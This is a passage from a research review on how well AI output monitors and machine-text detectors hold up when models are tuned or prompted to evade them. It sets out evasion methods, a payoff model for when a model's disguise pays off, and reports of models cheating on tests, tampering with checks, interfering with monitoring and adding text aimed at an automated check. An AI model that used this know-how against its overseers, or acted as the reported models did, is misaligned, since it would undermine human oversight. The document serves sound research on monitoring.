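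If such puzzles exist, then for some language models, no prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish some harmful prompts from innocent ones. Ball and colleagues proved a stronger result for outputs. For some models and kinds of harm, no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones, even if the filter uses more computing power than the model.

Ball and colleagues give two reasons for assuming that a prompt filter is weaker than the model. If a developer had an equally powerful filter that it trusted, it could use the filter instead of the untrusted model. A filter that powerful would also raise its own safety concerns. The assumption matches practice, too. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, notes that guard models are usually much smaller than the models they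 protect. It concludes that developers can't rely on outside filters that use far fewer resources than the model, and a text-feature monitor uses far fewer than even a small guard model.

These theorems show that such models can exist, not that any deployed model is one of them. Ball and colleagues accept that the behavior of the model in their proof may be contrived, but reply that a filter imposed from outside, for instance by a regulator, should work for every model. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will always work, but it is only weak evidence of how often one will fail on an ordinary model.

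The result for outputs also concerns harm that is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers. They point out that if anyone can easily tell whether an output is harmful, a filter for it is trivial to build. The theorems cover only filters without access to the model's internals, so they don't rule out monitors that use its internal activations.

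### Perfect monitors

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, examined when a monitor could avoid all mistakes on a model that can produce any possible text. Such a monitor exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the rules forbid it. This is possible when the rules are a list of banned phrases, but not when they ban programs that would do something harmful when run, because no algorithm can predict for every program whether it would cause that harm. Any monitor that enforces such a ban makes infinitely many mistakes.

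A monitor that makes infinitely many mistakes can still be wrong about only a tiny share of what a model actually writes, and Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum error rate. Real models also have a maximum output length. For any fixed length, a perfect monitor exists in principle, but there is no general method for building one.

But a low average error rate doesn't protect against an evader. If evaders account for a share α of uses, succeed with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ. For example, if 1 use in 1,000 comes from an evader who succeeds half the time, and each success causes $1 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $500 per use, however rarely the monitor makes mistakes on ordinary text.

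Amer and colleagues also show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specific actions, such as certain commands, if it observes every action and can stop banned ones in time. This holds even if nobody can predict from a program's text whether it will take those actions.

### Harmful text still has to work

Because a disguised text must still do what the evader wants, there is a limit to how far a disguise can lower TV. Suppose the harm lies in giving working instructions for something dangerous, and 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs also contains such instructions, perhaps because an authorised specialist asked for them. Every successful disguise still contains working instructions. A monitor that could recognise them would detect every bad output with a false positive rate of 0.1%, so TV is at least 0.999 however the evader words the text. In general, if a share u of harmless outputs could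 do the same harm,

TV ≥ 1 − u

For harm of this kind, a monitor is limited by the difficulty of recognising with little compute that the instructions work, not by the overlap between harmful and harmless text. Rewording can't bring the total variation distance between harmful and harmless text below 0.999 for the full text, but it may bring it close to 0 for a few simple features, unless they are conserved features.

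Machine-written text doesn't have to do anything that human writing doesn't, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two could in principle fall to 0. Sadasivan and colleagues' warning that detection will get harder as models improve therefore applies more strongly to machine-text detectors than to monitors of dangerous instructions.

Other harms depend on circumstances that the text may not reveal. An email that forwards a file is harmless if the user asked for it and may be theft if the user didn't. A flaw in a program may be a mistake or sabotage. In these cases u can be large, and a monitor that reads only the output may have almost no evidence for distinguishing harmful outputs from harmless ones.

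The developer can then give the monitor more to observe, such as the user's request or a record of what the agent did. Schnell explains that the limit set by TV applies to a particular set of observations, so collecting different evidence changes it. An examiner who can choose each question based on the previous answers can always do at least as well as one with a fixed list of questions.

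## What happens when a language model is optimised against a text detector?

Optimising a language model against a text detector usually makes that detector, and others that measure similar things, much less accurate. Other detectable signs often remain in the text until the optimisation targets them too. The best evidence comes from detectors of machine-written text, because researchers have repeatedly trained models against them and published the results.

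### What the detectors measure

Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text's words are. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and tends to produce words with high probabilities, so predictable text is more likely to be machine-written. DetectGPT refines this idea by rephrasing the text slightly and measuring how far its probability falls. Small changes tend to make machine-written text less probable but have no consistent effect on human writing. Binoculars compares how predictable the text is for two different models.

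Other detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. OpenAI released two well-known ones, built on a small language model called RoBERTa. A third approach, used by StyleDetect, measures style with a neural network trained to place texts by the same author close together, whatever their topic. StyleDetect then checks how close a new text is to samples from a known model.

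*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, often rated text from base models as overwhelmingly human. Base models have had no training as assistants. These detectors therefore don't necessarily measure whether a machine wrote the text. Much of what they detect is habits that models pick up in assistant training, and further training can change those habits.

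Current detectors are very accurate when nobody is trying to evade them. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that the latest version of Pangram detected 97.3% of fully machine-written documents on average, with a false positive rate of 0.3%.

### Tuning a model against a detector

Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) reported the first clear result in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against*. They tuned copies of Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to produce text that a particular detector scored as more human, while limiting how far each copy could drift from the original. The table shows the AUROC of five detectors before tuning and after tuning against each of three targets.

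| Detector | Before tuning | Tuned against RoBERTa-large | Tuned against word probability | Tuned against DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Word probability | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| DetectLLM (similar to DetectGPT) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.54 |

Every targeted detector performed much worse, and two scored below 0.5, which means they rated the model's text as more human than real human text. The effect spread mainly to detectors of the same kind. Tuning against RoBERTa-large also defeated RoBERTa-base but had no effect on DetectGPT. Tuning against DetectGPT made the model's text slightly easier for both RoBERTa detectors to detect.

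The commercial detector Originality, which also uses a model like RoBERTa, scored 0.99 before tuning. Its score fell to 0.62 when Llama 2 was tuned against it, and to 0.69 when Llama 2 was tuned against RoBERTa-large. Two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Winston, performed close to chance even before tuning. Xu and colleagues' finding may explain why, because this version of Llama 2 was a base model.

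AUROC understates how much detection falls at the low false positive rates that a developer would need. In a separate test, Nicks and colleagues tuned a small chat model to evade Originality on creative writing. One round of tuning lowered Originality's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.85, but its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 89% to 32%. A second round lowered that detection rate to 23%.

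Tuning also reduced the benefit of longer texts. Doubling the length raised RoBERTa-large's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.92 on the original model's text, but only from 0.63 to 0.67 on a tuned model's. The evasion also carried over to other tasks. After a chat model was tuned on answers to general requests, the detector's AUROC on its essays fell from 0.83 to 0.43.

The tuned models wrote slightly worse. Nicks and colleagues showed people 182 pairs of texts, one from the original model and one from the copy tuned against Originality, and 61% of the judgments favoured the original model's text. The two people who judged each pair disagreed 40% of the time, so the difference was small. Letting the tuned model drift further from the original made the evasion stronger and the writing worse. With the loosest limit on drift, RoBERTa-large's AUROC fell to 0.28, but GPT-4 picked the tuned model's text in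 only 41% of comparisons.

Nicks and colleagues concluded that reliable detection may be impossible in practice, because anyone can optimise a model against each new detector. They advised people to stop using detectors of machine-written text.

### Style as a remaining trace

In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) replied that such tuning barely changes a model's writing style. They tuned three open models in the same way and tested them on short Reddit comments. The table gives average AUROCs; Fast-DetectGPT is a quicker version of DetectGPT.

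| Detector | Before tuning | Tuned against Fast-DetectGPT | Tuned against StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Binoculars | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| StyleDetect | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

StyleDetect had an advantage because the researchers gave it 100 samples of each original model's writing. To check how much this mattered, they gave the same samples to a detector that compares meaning instead of style. Its AUROC was only 0.67, so the samples alone don't explain StyleDetect's result. A developer that monitors its own model could easily collect such samples.

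Even optimising a model directly against StyleDetect hardly affected the detector. Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that there is no single human style to aim for, so pushing a model away from a general "machine" style doesn't bring it close to any real person's. Another likely reason is that this kind of tuning favours some of the outputs a model already produces over others, which has little effect on style if those outputs all have a similar one.

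In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025) found that tuning left traces in features much closer to those a text-feature monitor would use. They tuned Llama 3.1 to prefer human-written news articles to its own. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detection rate of Mage, a learned classifier, fell from 99.7% to 5.7%. But the overall gap between the model's writing and human writing didn't shrink when measured over a large set of grammatical and other linguistic features. On a scale from 0 (identical averages) to 1 (complete separation), the gap was 0.763 before tuning and 0.764 afterwards.

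A simple classifier using those features still became much less accurate, and its F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.69. The texts still differed from human writing, but apparently in ways that no longer matched the classifier's weights, so a developer would probably have to retrain it to detect them. Many of the features were useful, since removing the ten most useful ones before tuning had lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

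### When style becomes the target

Rivera Soto and colleagues then built a system that uses examples of a person's writing to rewrite machine-written text in that person's style, and trained it to avoid detection. The system evaded all nine detectors they tried, including three based on style, when each detector had only one text to judge.

Detection recovered as the number of texts from the same source grew. On Reddit, the model tuned against Fast-DetectGPT became detectable with 5 comments, while the style-matching system stayed hard to detect with up to 50. The comments averaged about 58 tokens, so 50 of them total only about 2,900 tokens, or a few pages of text. On blog posts, which were less like the style-matching system's training data, 5 texts were enough to detect it. This agrees with the theory that many texts together can reveal a difference too small to see in one. Style matching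 therefore protects a single message much better than an account with a long history.

Matching a style can also introduce new signs of machine writing. An older style-transfer program lowered StyleDetect's AUROC from 0.98 to 0.87 but raised Binoculars' from 0.79 to 0.92. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports a similar effect when a small language model lightly reworded ChatGPT's answers to sound more informal. None of the detectors had a lower AUROC than on the originals, because the rewriting added the small model's own patterns.

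### Newer experiments on transfer

Two 2026 studies reached different conclusions about how well evasion transfers. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) trained a rewriting model against two detectors together and tested it on two others. The table gives detection rates at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | Used in training? | Original text | Ordinary paraphrase | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
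| RoBERTa-large | Yes | 20.3% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 38.8% | 14.8% | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | No | 36.7% | 15.8% | 0.2% |
| Mage | No | 84.3% | 72.0% | 8.9% |

The transfer was strong, but each new detector closely resembled one of the training detectors. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both use word probabilities, and Mage and RoBERTa-large are both learned classifiers. The study didn't test a style detector.

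The rewriter also overshot, lowering Binoculars' AUROC to 0.055, which means that Binoculars almost always scored the rewritten text as more human than real human writing. A detector that instead flagged unusually human scores would have an AUROC of 0.945 on the same texts. An evader could avoid this by aiming for a typical score, but it would need to know what that was.

The trained rewriter often changed the meaning of the text. Ranganath and Ramesh used a language model to estimate whether each rewritten text and its original implied each other. The average score was 0.97 out of 1 for ordinary paraphrases but 0.32 for the trained rewriter's output. A judge model rated the writing quality of that output at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for ordinary paraphrases.

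Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, found weaker transfer. They trained a small Llama model against one detector, built to stand in for a competition's unknown detectors. The share of its texts that passed as human rose from 1 in 66 to 39 in 66 with one attempt at each text, and to 65 in 66 with up to ten attempts. In the competition, their two entries came sixth and seventh.

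The tuned model's texts were shorter than the original model's, averaging 374 words instead of 551, and used a less varied vocabulary. Repeated word pairs rose from 14% to 22%. Shorter texts normally repeat themselves less, so the change in length does not explain this rise. A cheap monitor could measure all these features, but the study compared the tuned model only with the original, not with human writers.

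Evasion can also make detectors disagree. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) examined texts before and after a commercial tool rewrote them to avoid detection. For texts from 2023 to 2025, the rank correlation between Pangram's and GPTZero's scores fell from 0.74 to 0.19. Part of the drop may be because nearly all of Pangram's scores were close to zero after rewriting, which left little variation to compare.

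Some traces of machine authorship may survive even when somebody replaces all the wording. Rajendhran and colleagues trained a detector on outlines of documents, so that it measures the choice and order of ideas. They asked people to write 50 stories from outlines of machine-written stories, without seeing the originals. Pangram flagged 8% of the new stories, and the outline detector flagged 68%. The writers weren't trying to hide where the plot came from, so the test doesn't show how well the outline detector would work against a model trained to evade it.

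### Why some traces remain

This pattern arises because the tuning rewards the model for lowering the detector's score while keeping its outputs as close as possible to what they were. A property of the text therefore changes only if it affects the score or tends to vary with something that does.

Suppose a developer tunes a model against detector A and then measures detector B. Let ρ be the correlation between the two detectors' scores across the model's original outputs. If the scores are roughly normally distributed and the tuning finds the best trade-off between a lower score and a small change, then

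change in B's average score = ρ × change in A's average score

where each change is in standard deviations of that detector's original scores. If tuning lowers A's average by 2 standard deviations, B's falls by 1.8 when ρ is 0.9 and by only 0.2 when ρ is 0.1. If ρ is negative, B's average rises.

This fits Nicks and colleagues' results. Two RoBERTa classifiers probably give similar scores to the same texts, so tuning against one also defeats the other. A classifier and DetectGPT probably agree much less, so tuning against either barely weakens the other. The formula is only a rough guide, because real training may change a model in more complicated ways.

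A remaining trace offers only temporary protection. If the developer starts using detector B's score in training as well, instead of keeping B as a held-out monitor, B's accuracy can fall like A's. The developer then needs a third detector that measures something else, and eventually the remaining differences may be too small or too expensive to measure.

### Detecting authorship and detecting harm

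These experiments probably overstate how easily a model could disguise harmful text while keeping it functional, because Nicks and colleagues' models could write anything. In one example, the original model continued a news report from El Salvador with inflation figures, while the tuned model continued it with a story about Pakistani cricket. This counts as a success if the aim is only to look human, but a similar change to a set of dangerous instructions would have removed the instructions.

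But the remaining traces would be less useful for detecting harm than the experiments suggest. A style detector can show that a particular model wrote a text, but a developer monitoring that model already knows this. The model's harmless outputs have the same style, so detecting the style doesn't help to find the harmful ones. The developer needs a trace that distinguishes harmful outputs from harmless ones, and none of these studies tested for one.

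A falling score also means different things in the two tasks. Text from a tuned model is still machine-written, so a lower score from an authorship detector always means that the detector has become less accurate. A lower score from a harm monitor may instead mean that the model has stopped doing harm, which is what the developer wanted.

### What a falling reading means

A low reading is evidence of good behaviour only if good outputs are more likely than bad ones to produce it:

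P(good | low) / P(bad | low) = [P(good) / P(bad)] × [P(low | good) / P(low | bad)]

Suppose that before training, 99% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones get a low reading from a monitor. A low reading then multiplies the odds that an output is good by 9.9. If training against the monitor raises the share of bad outputs with a low reading to 95%, the same reading multiplies the odds by only 1.04. The monitor's results look better because more outputs get low readings, but a low reading is now almost no evidence that an output is good.

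*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) cites earlier research in which penalising a model for suspicious reasoning removed the visible signs of misbehaviour faster than the misbehaviour itself. Zhou and Tao's own experiment shows that a monitor that flags nothing is weak evidence about how a model behaves. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to write short programs and rewarded it for passing one visible test. The model could cheat by writing a program that passed the test without solving the problem. Two of their monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model was committed to its final answer, and the training penalised early commitment.

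Before training, each monitor distinguished cheating from honest outputs moderately well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73. Zhou and Tao trained the model three times with each monitor, changing only the random starting conditions. The monitor's median reading was exactly zero at the end of all six runs, but the model cheated in 9% to 16% of its outputs in three runs and 88% to 94% in the other three.

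Average readings were no better a guide. With one of the monitors, the run with the most cheating had the lowest average.

A third monitor, which used the model's internal activations, had an AUROC of 0.78 before training. Its readings were close to zero from the first recorded step of training, and the model cheated in at least 95% of its outputs in all three runs. The monitor failed because Zhou and Tao had tested it at one point in the model's output and applied it at another, where it didn't work, not because the model had learned to evade it. A developer who looked only at the readings couldn't have told whether the monitor was broken or the model was behaving well.

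Three runs per monitor can show that both outcomes occur with the same reading, but not how often each occurs. The setup also made a zero reading easy to reach, because it penalised an output only for scoring worse than other attempts at the same problem. Zhou and Tao were able to distinguish the runs by checking behaviour directly. They ran the programs on tests that were not used in the reward, and in the runs with the most cheating, no more than about 3% of outputs passed every test.

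## Can a capable model disguise its text on purpose, and does it?

Capable models can disguise their text when told to. Evaluators and developers have reported only a few cases in which a model seems to have tried to get around a check unprompted, but their methods could have missed many more. This strategic evasion is a choice, whereas models tuned against detectors learned to evade them because training rewarded it.

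### Four conditions

A model evades a monitor strategically only if it has a reason to, expects the monitor to measure certain features, can control those features, and can accept the resulting loss of usefulness. All four conditions must hold for the same output, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose a model has a reason to evade in 1 output in 1,000. If it correctly predicts what the monitor measures in half of those cases, can control the features in 80% of the remaining cases, and still produces a useful text in half of those, it evades the monitor in 1 output in 5,000.

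Greater capability probably helps a model most with guessing what the monitor measures and controlling its own text. If the model did both perfectly, the rate in this example would rise to 1 in 2,000. Training that changed how often the model had a reason to evade could make a much larger difference.

The conditions also affect one another. Suppose a model gains G if a harmful output passes and loses L if the monitor flags it. Disguising the output lowers the chance of a flag from q₀ to q₁ but costs c in lost usefulness. A disguise is better than no disguise if

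(q₀ − q₁)(G + L) > c

The model can also decide not to produce the harmful output at all, which gains and loses nothing. A disguised output is better than that only if

(1 − q₁)G − q₁L − c > 0

With G = 10, L = 90, c = 2 and q₀ = 0.9, a disguise that lowers the chance of a flag to 0.2 has an expected payoff of 8 − 18 − 2 = −12. That is far better than misbehaving without a disguise, but the model does better still by behaving well. If the disguise lowers the chance to 0.05, the payoff is 9.5 − 4.5 − 2 = 3, and evasion is worthwhile. So a model has little reason to try evasion if it has a lot to lose and can't tell how well its disguise works. A model that gives no weight to being caught has no reason to disguise anything either, and may misbehave openly.

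### People who hid their writing style

The best evidence on deliberate control of style comes from people. Stylometry identifies a text's author from measurable writing habits, such as sentence length and the frequency of common words. In *Adversarial Stylometry*, Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) tested whether untrained writers could defeat it.

Forty-five people recruited online each supplied at least 6,500 words of their formal writing, such as essays or work reports. Each then wrote a 500-word description of their neighbourhood while trying to hide their own style. They also read a 2,500-word sample of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and described their day in its style. The whole task took about an hour on average and paid up to five dollars.

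Brennan and colleagues trained three classifiers on the ordinary writing. One used nine simple measurements, including average sentence length and the number of different words. Another used the author's choices among synonyms. The most detailed used 557 features, 403 of which were the frequencies of function words such as "the" and "of". They tested the classifiers on random groups of 5 to 40 authors.

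On undisguised writing, all three classifiers did much better than chance. Even the one that used nine measurements identified the author 63% of the time in the smallest group, falling to 25% as the group grew. Guessing would be right 20% of the time with 5 authors and 2.5% with 40. When the writers hid their style, accuracy fell to around chance, and only the classifier with 557 features stayed above it. When they imitated McCarthy, the classifiers named him as the author up to 67% of the time, depending on the classifier. Machine-translating a passage into another language and back worked much less well as a disguise, and often changed the meaning.

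These results probably overstate how well the writers hid their style. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) points out that the original experiment had no control group. The disguised passages differed from the training samples in subject and purpose as well as style, so a person who described their neighbourhood without hiding anything might also have been harder to identify. Because the writers could say whatever they liked about their neighbourhoods, the experiment also doesn't measure how hard it is to disguise a text that has to keep its content.

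Brennan and colleagues also describe earlier work on the Federalist Papers, a set of anonymous 18th-century essays in favour of the American Constitution. Changes equivalent to 14 words in every 1,000 were enough to shift the attribution from James Madison to Alexander Hamilton. But the researchers altered the measured features rather than the text itself, so nobody knows whether a writer could make the same changes and keep the essays readable.

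### False stories rewritten to look true

Hiding a style is easier than imitating a particular class of text, because almost any change moves a writer away from their usual habits. To get past a harm monitor, an evader has to imitate text that the monitor treats as harmless. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) studied a problem of this kind in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, using a language model to rewrite the text.

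The researchers used an existing collection of personal stories. Some people had written about an event from the past six months and summarised it, and others had invented a story from the summary alone. They tested two classifiers on 243 true stories and 262 invented ones. The simpler classifier used 321 features, each a word or a short sequence of words. The other was a small language model that they had fine-tuned to recognise invented stories.

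GPT-4 models rewrote the invented stories under different instructions. Some instructions told the models to target human readers, either in general or those who treat detail as a sign of truth. One set told them to target the word-based classifier, and included its ten most important word stems and its score for the original story. The table gives the share of all stories, true and invented, that each classifier labelled correctly.

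| Version of the invented stories | Word-based classifier | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 78% |
| Rewritten to convince people | 64% | 71% |
| Rewritten with details that nobody can check | 65% | 77% |
| Rewritten for people who look for detail | 63% | – |
| Rewritten for the word-based classifier | 51% | – |

The word-based classifier did worse only on stories rewritten to fool it, where it did no better than guessing. People who judged stories by how detailed they were also did worse only on the rewrites aimed at them. Their AUROC was 0.58 on the originals, 0.50 on stories rewritten to fool people and 0.61 on stories rewritten to fool the classifier.

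A language model that only tried to sound honest had no effect on this monitor, because the monitor relied most on word stems such as "ago", "recent" and "year", not on what people associate with honesty. But a little specific knowledge was enough to affect it. The rewriting model made one attempt at each story and didn't see whether it had worked.

The disguised stories kept nearly the same meaning as the originals, with an average similarity of 0.95 out of 1. Readers who compared the stories with the summaries found them about as realistic as before (3.85 out of 5, against 3.89). However, an invented story only has to be believable, so it is close to the easiest kind of text to disguise without losing quality.

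The classifier was also weak. It caught 80% of the original invented stories but wrongly flagged 54% of the true ones, so the rewriting only had to lower its detection rate to 55% to make it useless. A more accurate monitor's detection rate would have to drop further. The rewriting also made the invented stories easier to distinguish by length. Stories aimed at the classifier averaged 215 words, compared with 358 for the true stories, a much wider gap than before the rewriting. A monitor that measured length, or one retrained on rewritten stories, might have caught many of them.

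### How far current models meet the conditions

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested for cheating sometimes broke a task's rules unprompted. The term "cheating" here does not imply that a model intended to deceive anyone, and AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more. A model that breaks a rule to finish a task has a reason to evade a monitor only if it expects detection to have consequences.

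The evidence that models expect to be watched is stronger. According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), frontier models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. But a model can suspect it is being watched without knowing what a particular monitor measures. Kleinberg and colleagues' results suggest that this lack of knowledge matters a great deal when the monitor counts unexpected words. It matters less when the monitor uses obvious features, such as a list of threatening phrases.

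Most of the official evidence about control concerns models' written reasoning, which is harder for them to control than their answers. Assistants routinely follow instructions about tone, length and vocabulary in their answers. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that models had little control over their reasoning, even when they knew somebody was monitoring it. By November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) had concluded that OpenAI's models would become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale, although the paper calls its measures imperfect.

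The two OpenAI studies also differ on the effect of training. The earlier one found that models had less control after more post-training, while Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase control. Developers therefore can't assume that a limit found in one generation of models will apply to the next. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that oversight in general depends on properties of current AI systems that are likely to erode.

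The need for disguised output to still serve the model's goal probably limits evasion most, at least for actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings. *Loss of Oversight* describes monitoring a model's actions as a minimum level of oversight for tasks where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. In both cases, the model can't remove the evidence without giving up what it was trying to do.

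### Evasion on request and evasion unprompted

Tests in which a model is told to evade a monitor measure its ability to do so, but give little evidence of whether it would try without being told. In AISI's December tests of this kind, recent models evaded a monitor more often than earlier ones. The most successful model refused to take part in most of its runs, and 凤凰网科技 notes that the model's success rate excludes those refusals. AISI gives no figures for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use.

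In an intermediate case, a model knows about the monitor but nobody has told it to evade. OpenAI found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know a monitor is reading it. This gives the monitor less evidence, whether the agents are concealing something or simply writing differently for an audience.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which covers models released up to that October, found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted to, but that there was "not yet evidence" that they attempted this spontaneously. In the spring of 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reported no confirmed sabotage of safety research by any of the four models it tested. Two of the models often refused to do the research, but did so openly.

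Other reports from 2026 are less reassuring:

- AISI found that one new model was more likely than its predecessor to continue sabotage already under way and to give outputs that misrepresented its reasoning, although a later model did not seem to share these tendencies.
- Anthropic described a case in which a model, apparently unprompted, added text that seemed to be aimed at an automated check, according to akulakov, in *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*.
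- OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to interfere with the monitoring of their own work, but their reasoning remained transparent when they did so, as 凤凰网科技 relates.

These findings don't directly contradict the 2025 statement, which was about models deliberately underperforming in tests and trying to copy themselves, but they do make it out of date as a general description of how models behave around oversight. Of the three, only Anthropic's case closely resembles strategic evasion of a text-feature monitor, and one case isn't enough to tell how common such evasion is.

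### Do models seldom try, or do evaluators seldom notice?

Much of the misbehaviour that evaluators have found was poorly hidden, which suggests that models seldom try to hide it. AISI saw models consider in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway. A model carefully evading its monitors would probably not write this down. OpenAI's agents also left their reasoning readable while they interfered with monitoring. AISI judged in May 2026 that existing oversight methods largely worked well on current systems, which would be surprising if those systems were constantly and skilfully evading them.

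However, evaluators would see much the same record if models were evading monitors successfully. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless if it recognised a test, then behave differently in use. AISI treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed cases. It also found that models often didn't mention cheating in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit to it when asked.

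The size of this problem depends on how much evasion the evaluators would recognise. If they examine N independent outputs and find no evasion, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below

3 / (N × d)

where d is the share of evasions that they would recognise. With 3,000 outputs and perfect recognition, the limit is 0.1%. If the evaluators would recognise only 5% of evasions, the limit is 2%, and if they would recognise none, the outputs reveal nothing about the rate. The limit also applies only to behaviour in the test. A model that evades less when it suspects a test could have a higher rate in ordinary use.

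Evaluators can estimate d by testing their methods on known cases of misbehaviour, as AISI did for its cheating monitor with examples that people had found by hand. But the known cases don't include the best-hidden ones, so the estimate is likely to be too high for strategic evasion. Evaluators can also build scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, but the experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about whether the results are meaningful.

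The handful of known cases leaves the same uncertainty. Five discovered attempts would imply about 10 in total if evaluators recognise half of all attempts, and about 500 if they recognise 1%. The low figure currently seems more plausible, because models control their text imperfectly and widespread attempts should have produced many visible failures. This argument weakens as models' control improves. The text may already reveal little, since in Anthropic's case the model's written reasoning gave no sign of what the added text was for, and the evidence of its purpose came from the model's internal activations.

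## Which monitoring designs hold up under adaptive pressure?

The designs that hold up best use evidence an evader can't easily change, or withhold the verdicts an evader would learn from. Monotone classifiers built on conserved features are one example. The other designs depend less on particular features, and most work better in combination.

### From message words to sender identity

Email providers still filter messages by content, but they now also check who sent them, which a spammer can't disguise by rewording. The owner of a domain such as example.com can publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail (SPF) or add a cryptographic signature to each message (DKIM). The receiving provider checks the sending server against the list or verifies the signature, and a message with a forged sender fails the check.

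Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that Gmail users received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages after Gmail began to require some form of authentication. In 2024, Gmail introduced stricter rules for bulk senders, those that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses (SiliconANGLE, 2023). According to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Google later reported that unauthenticated messages fell by 265 billion, or 65%, in 2024 and that 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice.

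Gmail can safely tell senders why their mail failed an authentication check, because they can pass only by meeting Google's requirements. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* lists error codes that identify the requirement a sender hasn't met. If a word filter gave this kind of feedback, spammers would learn which words to change.

These figures count unauthenticated messages, not spam. A spammer can register a domain and authenticate it correctly, so authentication helps mainly by letting a provider link each message to the sender's earlier ones. Gmail expects senders to keep the share of messages reported as spam by users below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%, according to Suped, an email security company. For someone who sends 5,000 messages a day, 0.3% is 15 complaints. Rewording the advertisement doesn't help if recipients still recognise it as spam.

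Sender reputation fails when the spammer can get a new identity cheaply or take over someone else's. It also takes time to work, because nobody can complain until some spam has been delivered. Providers therefore still need content filters. Google said in 2023 that Gmail's defences stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day. At that volume, missing 0.1% would let through about 15 million messages a day.

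A developer already knows which model wrote an output, so authenticating the model adds nothing. The closest equivalents are checking the identity of the user who made the request and keeping records of an agent's actions that the agent can't edit.

### Held-out monitors

A held-out monitor avoids the feedback loop that *hacktrace* (2026) describes, which arises when developers train a model on a monitor's verdicts. But it can still become less accurate if it resembles a monitor that the developer uses in training.

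Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) measured how much accuracy a monitor loses when a model is trained against it, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems that it could pass by tampering with the tests instead of solving the problem. A larger model, Qwen3 235B, judged the answers, and the training penalised those it flagged. In the three runs they examined, this judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges that weren't used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

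The estimates are rough, with a confidence interval of 19% to 50% for one held-out judge. But the pattern agrees with earlier experiments on detectors of machine-written text, where text that evaded one detector mainly evaded similar ones. All four judges here were language models that read the same answers with the same instructions. A developer would probably do better to hold out a monitor that uses different evidence, such as the results of tests that the model can't access.

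A held-out monitor can also lose its independence gradually. If it detects a problem, the developer will want to change the training and check again, and each check influences which model the developer keeps. These checks leak far less information about the monitor than training on its scores would. Choosing the best of eight versions conveys at most 3 bits (log₂ 8), whereas training may use a score for each of millions of outputs. A developer can limit the leak by checking rarely and replacing the monitor after many checks.

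### Limiting feedback

Developers who use a monitor in training can limit how much the model learns from it. Wong and colleagues compared a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, a fixed penalty for any output above the threshold, and dropping flagged outputs from the training data. They also varied the penalty size and the threshold.

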